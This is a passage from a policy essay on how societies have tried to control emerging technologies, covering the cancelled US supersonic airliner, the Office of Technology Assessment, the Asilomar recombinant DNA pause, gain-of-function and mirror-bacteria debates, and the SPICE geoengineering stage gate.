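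Meanwhile the design moved further from Kennedy's targets. Boeing won the contract with a wing that pivoted in flight, found the machinery too heavy, and replaced it with a much larger aircraft. The history in *The Supersonic Transport* (2019) gives the figures:

| | Kennedy's target, 1963 | Boeing's later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom when cruising (pounds per square foot) | Under 1.5 | 2 |
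| Boom when accelerating (pounds per square foot) | Under 2 | 3.5 |
| Engine noise | No louder than existing jets | Far louder to the side than any existing jet |

The project continued despite the missed targets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both ran the project and decided whether Boeing had met its specifications. The physicist Richard Garwin later told Congress that each time Boeing fell short, the FAA issued new specifications for a less desirable aircraft. In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews. Senior officials wrote the first, which was highly unfavourable, and a panel of outside experts including Garwin wrote the second, which recommended ending the programme. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying, as Kennedy had, that the United States should lead the world in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes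 that, by then, all three of the dangers Kennedy had listed had come true.

Congress was no quicker to act on the evidence. A congressman obtained the officials' review in the autumn of 1969, but both houses still approved the money by large majorities. Boeing was based in Washington state, whose two senators chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending, so their colleagues had reasons not to oppose them. The aircraft was already entrenched, even though it had no passengers and no airline depended on it.

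The votes changed only after the public became involved. William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in his spare time, sending out press releases and maps of the areas where people would hear the booms. Environmental groups made the airliner an issue in the 1970 elections. Economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith published statements against it. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew another showing that nearly every state would pay more in tax than it received.

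In May 1970 the House approved the funds by only 13 votes, and in December the Senate refused them by 52 to 41. The House also refused them in March 1971, by 215 to 204, under a new procedure that recorded each member's vote. Days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*. Supporters tried once more in May, but the Senate struck out their $85.3 million by 58 to 37, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*.

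Some of the most alarming evidence was wrong. James McDonald, an atmospheric scientist, testified that water vapour from 500 supersonic aircraft could thin the ozone layer enough to cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Within months other researchers found that water vapour had almost no effect on ozone, though another scientist then calculated that nitrogen oxides from the engines would do serious damage. The ozone claims probably mattered less than the headlines suggested, since *The Supersonic Transport* attributes the final votes mainly to a tight budget and to testimony that the aircraft would barely cover its costs.

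The opponents could win because the project had a single source of money. The government had spent nearly $1 billion, and the work needed a new appropriation to continue. A majority could stop it by refusing that appropriation, without having to define supersonic airliners, pass a law against them, or enforce a ban. Boeing remained free to build the aircraft privately, but Heppenheimer explains that it had borrowed so heavily for its 747 jumbo jet that it had almost no room to borrow more.

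Congress could end the American supersonic airliner programme but not foreign ones. Britain and France kept paying for the Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. After Congress ended the American programme, however, an FAA rule against sonic booms over land limited where supersonic airliners could fly in the United States.

### An office that could only inform

*New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) finds that Congress created the OTA more because of its rivalry with the president than to prevent another such project. Legislators had complained since the early 1960s that nearly all their technical advice came from the executive branch, often from the people seeking funding. Representative Charles Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the expertise of the agencies. The disputes over the airliner and missile defence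 made the complaint more pressing.

Emilio Daddario, the congressman who developed the proposal, also wanted society to manage technology more deliberately and to anticipate its side effects, above all on the environment. Industry critics called this "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that societies were too complex for anyone to work out a technology's effects, even past ones, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Daddario replied that he had no intention of regulating anything, and supporters increasingly presented the office as a source of information.

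Some members also feared that the office would make policy in their place. The House therefore removed the president's appointees from its governing board before passing the bill by 256 to 118, and Nixon signed it in October 1972. The resulting design, which Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* sets out in detail, kept the office under close control:

- *The board.* Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set the office's policies and appointed its director, who sat with them but had no vote.
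- *Requests.* The chair of any congressional committee could ask for an assessment, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board.
- *Evidence.* Federal agencies had to supply information when the office asked for it, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents.
- *Outside advice.* Ten members of the public, mostly eminent scientists or engineers, sat on an advisory council with the heads of two other congressional agencies. The council could review the office's work only when the board asked it to.

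The staff and a panel of advisers defined each study's questions, often with help from contractors, and consulted experts and interested groups. After reviewers had checked the draft, the finished report went to the committee that had requested it and usually to the public. It compared the options without recommending one. A study could take 18 months or more. The office's budget grew from $2 million in the first year to $21.3 million in 1995, and in the office's last decade Congress capped its own staff at 143. In just over twenty years the office produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

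By law, the office's basic function was to give "early indications" of a technology's good and bad effects. In practice, committees asked about issues they were already handling. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, proposed the first study because drug manufacturers and government experts had given his health subcommittee contradictory testimony about generic medicines. The board had planned to hear from the advisory council before choosing topics, but the council wasn't due to meet for a month and the board would not wait. The council's chairman resigned in 1975. The office's second director, an active environmentalist, drew up a list of priorities for study and stayed scarcely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, who stayed for 14 years, surveyed the committees annually to find out what they wanted.

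Kunkle concludes that the office came to give advice on request and never developed the monitoring role Daddario had imagined. This matters for the dilemma of control because legislators tend to ask about a technology once it has led to a bill, a budget request or a dispute, and by then it usually has defenders.

### Whether the reports changed decisions

The OTA's clearest challenge to a technology still in development came in 1984, when one of its studies cast doubt on whether the Strategic Defense Initiative could work. The initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", was President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the programme and from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the study's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank,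 thought the reviewers were biased too. The administration accused the office of exposing defence secrets, but the charge proved unfounded.

The programme continued, and according to Kunkle the office largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still calling its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". An office with a board of politicians could publish an unwelcome finding about a president's favourite project, but it suffered for doing so and could not make anyone act on the finding.

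The generic drugs study avoided that kind of trouble by helping a committee weigh conflicting testimony. But it covered copies of medicines already in use, so it could not serve as an early warning.

The Congressional Research Service credits the assessments of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with helping to shape public debate and laws on energy, health care, the environment and national security. That is plausible, since the OTA worked closely with committees, but it is hard to test. Its reports were one influence among many, and it made no policy recommendations that could be traced into law. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson judges both technology assessment and environmental impact assessment more harshly. He finds that they rarely achieved their aim of informing decisions about risk in advance, and that they shifted to easier questions or became mostly procedural.

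The airliner gives a further reason for doubt, since the damning review that Congress had in 1969 did not change its vote.

### The closure in 1995

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and the next year they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. They and earlier critics gave several reasons.

The main argument in the House against the office was that other agencies could do the same work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, made this case while conceding that the office had done a good job. Later events give the argument little support. Congress used the National Academies, which advise the government on science, more often at first, but soon went back to using them as little as before. No other congressional agency began serious technology assessment until 2002, and Congress would have had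 less reason to rebuild this capacity if it had been redundant.

The complaint about slowness is better founded, since supporters of the office made it too. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often arrived well after the decision. The evidence is mostly the recollections of people who used the reports, not a count of late ones. But producing quick answers would have made the office look redundant because, as Kunkle pointed out just before the closure, long studies were the only thing that still set it apart from Congress's general research service. Claiming a bolder role would have confirmed Republican suspicions.

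Critics suspected the office of bias, citing the missile defence study and the early influence of Senator Kennedy, a prominent liberal. But its board had equal numbers from both parties, and even the Heritage Foundation's hostile 1984 paper praised its quality controls overall. The accusation may have mattered more than whether it was true. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview about the office's history, the speaker recalls that observers doubted from the start that such an agency could survive in a highly partisan Congress, and accepts that they were arguably right.

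The stated purpose of the wider cuts was to save money, but the sums involved were small. One proposal would have moved the office's work to the Congressional Research Service, cut 50 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Congress closed the office without adopting it, which suggests that cost was not the whole explanation. Congress did this by ending the office's funding, as it had with the airliner, and never repealed the 1972 Act.

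### Citizens in Denmark, designers in the Netherlands

Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation whose work the Congressional Research Service summarises, argued that the OTA's reports made policy analysis look objective and hid the value judgements involved. He also thought the office never learned how to bring in the informed views of ordinary people. It consulted organised interest groups at length, but such groups, including trade associations and campaign groups, already have positions to defend.

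The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the 1980s, tried to fill this gap with the *consensus conference*. The organisers recruited about fifteen citizens with no special knowledge of the subject. Over two weekends the panel read background material and chose its questions. It then questioned experts in public for several days, wrote a report of conclusions that all its members could accept, and presented it to politicians and the press.

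The most frequently cited effect followed the first conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The panel objected to genetic engineering of animals, and parliament then excluded such projects from a national biotechnology research programme. As with the American airliner, the decision was about what the state would fund. The panel's influence is also hard to judge, because parliament was already uneasy about genetic engineering and might have done the same without it.

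Genus and Stirling describe a general weakness of public engagement exercises: the important commitments are often made earlier and elsewhere. A panel may debate how to use a technology after ministers and companies have decided to develop it. Denmark's conferences could claim more influence than most because their sponsor, the Board, was close to parliament. The Danish state nevertheless withdrew the Board's core funding in 2011, and the Board continued as an independent foundation that has to find its own projects.

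Dutch researchers and officials developed *constructive technology assessment* in the 1980s on the premise that even an excellent report may be useless if it arrives after the design is settled. Assessors work with a technology's designers during development. They bring in likely users and others whom the product may affect, explore how people might respond to it, and use what they learn to revise the design. The process repeats as the design changes, so it does not depend on any single forecast being right.

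This is the closest of these designs to Collingridge's own remedy, because it treats learning and correction as continuous. It also addresses both halves of the dilemma together, since the people who learn about a problem can also change the design. But it depends on their willingness to do so. A developer who would lose a market by changing course can listen and carry on, and assessors cannot penalize that choice. Even when the method works, it mostly affects a technology's design, and any delay is a by-product. Proponents of responsible innovation later adopted many of its ideas.

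### Public assessment of AI

The US Congress began to rebuild its ability to assess technology in 2001, when it asked its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to run a trial. The first study, on using fingerprints and other body measurements for border security, appeared in November 2002. By April 2020 the GAO had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. It created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. That year the House voted $6 million to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final spending act did not include the money.

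The number of congressional committee staff, who were meant to read the assessments, fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to a National Academy of Public Administration review cited by the Congressional Research Service. The academy recommended a new advisory office whose main job would be to help Congress use the scientific advice it already received.

In April 2025 the GAO published an assessment of generative AI's energy and water use and its risks to people, including unsafe systems and lost privacy. The GAO found that developers generally did not report details of their energy and water use, which limited estimates of the environmental effects. Its policy options included improving reporting and leaving current policy unchanged. Collingridge was concerned with the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects, but some of the facts missing here already exist inside companies.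 Congress could therefore reduce the information problem by requiring companies to disclose more.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of European policymakers, academics and others, conducted in 2024, in which 29 people answered at least one round. Respondents tended to rate measures for public involvement in AI policy, such as citizen panels, as desirable but less likely than other policies. They also agreed that whether Europe's AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on their technical wording. The sample was small and included almost nobody from industry, so the results are a better guide to opinion among people who work on regulation than to what governments will do.

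Congress could reopen the OTA by funding it, because the Act of 1972 is still in force. The board's power to subpoena documents might make the office more useful for AI than it was for most earlier technologies, because so much of the evidence is privately held. But the Act does not let the office delay the training or release of a model, and it does not require Congress to respond to a warning. Private companies also pay for most advanced AI development, so even legislators who took a warning seriously could not slow the work by refusing an annual appropriation, as Congress did with the airliner.

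## Pauses in biological research

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering. No law required a halt and no accident had happened. The pause held for seven months, until participants at a conference agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Similarly, the US government stopped funding some experiments on dangerous viruses from 2014 to 2017, and in December 2024 a group of scientists argued against building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules. Unlike technology assessment offices, which could only advise decision-makers, the researchers or the agencies that funded them could stop the work in these cases.

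### One laboratory stops

In 1971 the Stanford laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. The laboratory planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg consulted colleagues and suspended the experiment.

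Mertz then helped find a much easier way to join pieces of DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that she used it to make the virus hybrid in June 1972 and sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco, used the method to insert recombinant bacterial genes into *E. coli* in 1973. Later that year they and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, got bacteria to copy frog DNA. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after they had finished it. In Yi's account, the halt on tumour viruses gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity, so Berg's restraint lost him the lead without slowing the field.

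Boyer described the early results at a conference in June 1973. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

### The 1974 letter

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- *Type 1* would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have.
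- *Type 2* would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The worry in both cases was that *E. coli* can live in people and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a harmful gene might spread far beyond the laboratory. The signatories asked for less restraint with ordinary animal DNA, saying that researchers should "carefully weigh" using it. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

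Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, state that everyone observed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees but notes that many scientists protested. Berg and Singer organised the response, so they are not neutral witnesses. The letter also provided for no inspections, but scientists in a small field tend to hear what their rivals are doing, and they would have had good reason to expose anyone who broke the moratorium.

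The request was easy to accept because it was narrow and would probably end with the planned meeting. Its signers, including Cohen and Boyer, were also giving something up. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, promised to stop his ongoing type 1 experiments and circulated a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

Others suspected the Americans' motives. The Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann recalled hearing that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would exploit their early results while a moratorium kept everyone else out (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). European scientists therefore wanted to help write the rules. Berg added the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner to the organising committee, and European governments helped pay for their scientists to attend the meeting.

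### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 60 came from outside the United States. Berg chose the final list of invitees. Sixteen journalists attended the conference on condition that they publish nothing until it ended. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH after the conference and issued its rules on the research, reconstructs the four days from tapes and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

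The participants disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and several stood to lose from a strict classification of their own experiments. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for the moratorium to end without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Brenner then asked whether anyone believed that even the work on bacteria carried no hazard. He also led a session on *biological containment*, which means using bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. That evening a group of researchers stayed up designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

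The idea helped break the deadlock because it offered a way to reduce a risk that nobody could measure. The conference agreed that containment should match the estimated risk, and that both physical barriers and weakened organisms counted as containment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

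| Level of risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps organisms inside, weakened host organisms | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria |
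| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts | Making the most virulent human pathogens resistant to more drugs |

The conference ruled out some experiments at every containment level. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of organisms that could make harmful products.

On the third evening, lawyers described how scientists might be liable for an accident and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a draft. The next morning, an overwhelming majority voted to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the full statement. Cohen protested that he could not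 support something without seeing the wording.

### What people learned during the pause

The seven-month pause produced little evidence about whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal genes could infect higher organisms. They called their risk estimates "difficult and intuitive at first". Some useful evidence already existed, including data two British researchers presented at Asilomar suggesting that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb such findings. Experts did not dismiss the fear that K-12 could become a dangerous pathogen until a 1977 conference in Falmouth.

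Part of the difficulty was that the best evidence would come from the experiments researchers had deferred. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later asked how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". Unlike a longer halt on all work, the containment levels offered a way around this problem by letting researchers learn from less worrying experiments first and from others behind stronger barriers.

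The pause did give them time to agree on the levels, plan weakened organisms and set up a body that could revise the rules. This was preparation in the sense used in the earlier worked examples, and seven months was enough for it because the task was small.

### Rules that tightened and then loosened

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes.

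Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines bound only research the NIH funded. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on their own researchers. Agencies could enforce the guidelines through their grants but had no such power over private companies, most of which complied voluntarily. In 1977 Congress considered bills ranging from laboratory licensing to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, but none reached a vote in either house.

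Officials loosened the rules in stages:

- *December 1978.* The NIH issued revised guidelines with a procedure for changing them. Anyone could see a proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public.
- *January 1980.* The NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments using K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. Many researchers now had to notify only a local committee.
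- *July 1981.* Research with K-12 and a few other hosts became exempt.
- *April 1982.* The NIH simplified the guidelines again but kept them mandatory for institutions it funded. Two scientists had proposed making them a voluntary code, and the committee instead backed the mandatory version by 17 votes to 3.

This is a good example of corrigibility applied to regulation. The first rules were probably too strict, and officials could relax them without a new law. But the first real relaxation came nearly four years after Asilomar, and some precautions were expensive to undo. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe a high-risk containment laboratory in Heidelberg that European biologists built and that the looser rules soon made obsolete.

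Compliance also weakened as the field became more commercial. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the containment rules. Yi takes this as evidence against Stanford's claim that its patent would help keep the technology safe. It also suggests that the voluntary halt came at a lucky moment, when scientists could see the commercial promise but few had yet built companies around it.

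### Cambridge, Massachusetts

The scientists' agreement among themselves did not settle the matter for people living near their laboratories. Harvard planned a special facility for recombinant DNA work, and the Cambridge city council held a packed hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH guidelines came out. Ann Arbor, Michigan, had been the first city to consider local rules, but Cambridge's debate became the most visible. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the Cambridge debate turned the hazard from a question of national research policy into one of urban public health.

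In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4, the NIH's two highest levels of physical containment. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council also appointed a review board of nine residents, none of them a research scientist. *Current Opinion* (1976), by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists, complained that work at the lower levels could continue. The group argued that the official ranking of risk had no experimental basis. If the ranking was wrong, the supposedly safer experiments might be more dangerous to residents, because they took place behind weaker barriers.

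The review board recommended letting the research proceed under extra conditions. Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to ban it completely, but his amendment failed, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. The council passed the rules 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to:

- use a certified weakened host for all P3 work
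- put a community representative on each institution's safety committee
- try to monitor whether experimental organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their guts
- report unusual illnesses among those workers to the city.

The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories. Science for the People had wanted a national moratorium until there were democratic procedures, a new assessment of the risks and alternative techniques, but the Cambridge result was much closer to what the scientists wanted. Many scientists had feared that public involvement would lead to prohibition, but nine residents with time to study the subject added safeguards and let the research continue.

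### What the scientists left out

Asilomar's organisers asked how to protect laboratory workers, the public and the environment from an accident. Critics object that this question left out most of what people cared about. In an open letter at the conference, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the public should share in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

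Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left out ethics deliberately, because they had little time and the applications were still speculative. Safety was more urgent, and a four-day conference that tried to settle the future of human genetic engineering would probably have settled nothing. This defence is weaker for commerce, which was not speculative, since Berg already knew that Stanford was trying to patent the technique. It is weaker still for weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the possible use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons one of the most significant but under-studied aspects of the meeting. In 1982 the NIH committee decided against adding a ban on such work, reasoning that the 1972 international treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly running a large weapons programme.

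The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* makes the broader criticism that self-government by scientists won them public acquiescence for a while but eventually led to distrust. This is hard to test because trust in science has also declined for many other reasons. The narrow framing had a clear practical benefit, because scientists who disagreed about ethics and politics could still agree on safety measures such as air locks. But it also meant that their agreement provided no way to slow the technology for any reason except an accident.

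### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped that such work would show which mutations to watch for in nature, but opponents feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

After a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House announced a funding pause in October 2014. The government would not fund new experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

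This definition was harder to apply than the one in the 1974 letter. Berg's group had described the materials that researchers should not combine, which anyone could check in advance. The 2014 rule depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, and researchers often do such experiments to find that out, so the definition was itself subject to the information problem.

The NIH commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It put little weight on absolute probabilities because good data on human error in laboratories were scarce. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. Officials ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began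 reviewing proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. To get funding, researchers had to show that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well.

This pause lasted more than three years, much longer than the one in 1974, and ended with case-by-case review instead of agreement that the danger was small. The dispute returned after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that extended oversight to all federal funders. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until they had finished. The order also called for a plan to deal with research that has no federal funding, which a funding pause cannot directly affect. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological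 Risks*, suggests that public agencies' decisions also influence privately funded scientists, but this influence is weaker than control over a grant.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, though chemists make individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

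Scientists were once enthusiastic about mirror life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis described it as a safe, separate biology that would not interact with ordinary organisms. Factories could have used mirror microbes that never caught infections. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Church, argued in the journal *Science* that this separateness made mirror life dangerous.

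The group argues that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because they identify invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food that has no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group believes nobody should create mirror life unless evidence dispels these concerns. Members of the group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. James Smith of the fund told a Japanese symposium that mirror life might be possible within 10 to 30 years, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*.

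This considerably weakens the information problem. Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, but biologists can work out from known chemistry how it might do harm. Early petrol-car designers had no comparable account of smog. The biologists' account is still incomplete. Experts at a meeting held by the UK Government Office for Science in January 2025 noted that "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". This is a reason for caution, because a mirror organism could replicate itself, so even a small trial could cause the full damage. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by testing how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

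*Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* describes how the proposal has fared since. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee mentioned the risks in a report that year, and experts met in Paris, in Manchester and at a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace workshop. The paper proposes a way to detect mirror organisms using light, in case somebody makes one. None of this binds laboratories. The proposal has also not yet been tested as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research was, because no scientist has to give up an experiment that would soon work. The hardest decision may be where to stop, since each step towards a mirror cell could have a legitimate use in medicine.

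### Why stopping was possible

The 1974 pause depended most on the small size of the field. It worked before any funder had imposed a rule because the researchers knew one another and needed one another's materials and good opinion. Public money became important afterwards, when officials had to turn a promise into lasting rules, and it was the main means of enforcing the 2014 pause. Neither the field's small size nor public money would have been enough if many companies had already depended on the work. The insulin race shows how quickly companies can come to depend on it.

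It also helped that the 1974 letter let most research continue, including commercially promising work such as putting harmless animal genes into bacteria. A halt to all genetic engineering would have required far more of the same small community, and Science for the People, which sought one, never won agreement to it. Research on mirror bacteria shares these advantages for now, because few laboratories have the skills for it and nobody sells a product that needs a mirror cell.

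It is harder to say whether these pauses made anyone safer. Parson warns that a good outcome may mean only that people took a dangerous step and were lucky. For recombinant DNA, later evidence raises a third possibility, that there was little danger to begin with. Berg and Singer report millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and biologists have found that genes move between species in nature. If a million similar experiments cause no harm, the chance of harm in each is probably below about three in a million. This is reassuring about ordinary genetic engineering, but it is not evidence that the containment worked. Around the time of a first, smaller Asilomar meeting in 1973, Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed to the virus. Nobody fell ill, but this was due more to the mildness of the virus than to the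 precautions.

Fredrickson argues that a fair judgment of Asilomar should ignore what people learned afterwards. By that standard, the participants did well to prohibit the most dangerous experiments and to expect their rules to change. They also restarted research while admitting they knew almost nothing about some of the hazards, and they did not know how much protection their barriers gave.

The record of safe experiments is much less informative for gain-of-function research, because far fewer have been done and one accident could kill millions. Fifty experiments without an accident would rule out only an accident risk above about 6% per experiment. There is no such record for mirror bacteria, and the group that called for restraint opposes the experiments that would produce one.

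## The SPICE balloon test and the evidence on responsible innovation

In 2011 a British research council used its control over a grant to hold back an experiment that almost everybody considered harmless. Engineers wanted to pump 150 litres of water up a hose to a balloon floating a kilometre above a field. The council was trying out responsible innovation, and the episode is still the best-documented test of that approach. The US government later used its control over grants in the same way to hold back gain-of-function research.

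The experiment was part of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project on solar geoengineering. The method it studied would cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. One way to get the particles there would be through a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a giant helium balloon. The water test was a model at one-twentieth of that height, meant mainly to show engineers how the balloon and hose moved in the wind.

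### The stage gate

SPICE began in March 2010 at a "sandpit", a five-day event where researchers, most of whom had never met, devised projects and competed for money. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a large public funder, gave the project £1.6 million. For *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (2016), Murphy, Parry and Walls interviewed people on all sides of the events that followed. They found that the organisers had selected only two social scientists for the sandpit. One participant recalled that ethics came up at the start, got lost, and returned "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded". The council then decided that the balloon test, unlike the rest of the project, would have to pass a stage gate.

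The stage-gate method started as a description of how high-performing firms develop new products, according to Trott, Baxter and colleagues in *The changing context of innovation management*. At each gate, a firm decides whether to keep funding the product. The five criteria for SPICE were rather different from this commercial test. Richard Owen, an environmental scientist who had moved into research policy, wrote them, and a panel questioned the team about them on 15 June 2011. The sociologist Phil Macnaghten chaired the panel, and the other members were a second sociologist, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an environmental campaigner.

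The panel found that the team had met the first two criteria and needed to do more on the other three. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes what the panel asked for.

| Criterion | Panel's view in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks and can manage them | Met |
| The test complies with regulations | Met |
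| The team explains the project's nature and purpose clearly | More needed: a communication plan for people living near the site |
| The team has described possible applications and effects, and will keep reviewing them | More needed: a "living document" on risks, ethics and social questions |
| The team understands the views of the public and of interested groups | Partly met: a public dialogue had taken place, but the team still had to consult interested groups |

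The panel called this result "pass pending", although members had agreed that failing one criterion would mean failing the whole gate. One member told Murphy and colleagues that this rule created some pressure to choose "pass pending" over "fail". The day after the meeting, Matthew Watson, the volcano scientist who led SPICE, wrote on his blog that the team had passed, pending some further effort. In September, two of the universities and another research council announced that the test would probably take place within months, and cited the stage gate as evidence that they were acting responsibly. Macnaghten and Owen wrote in *Nature* that November that the project would remain under review until the panel met again, which it never did.

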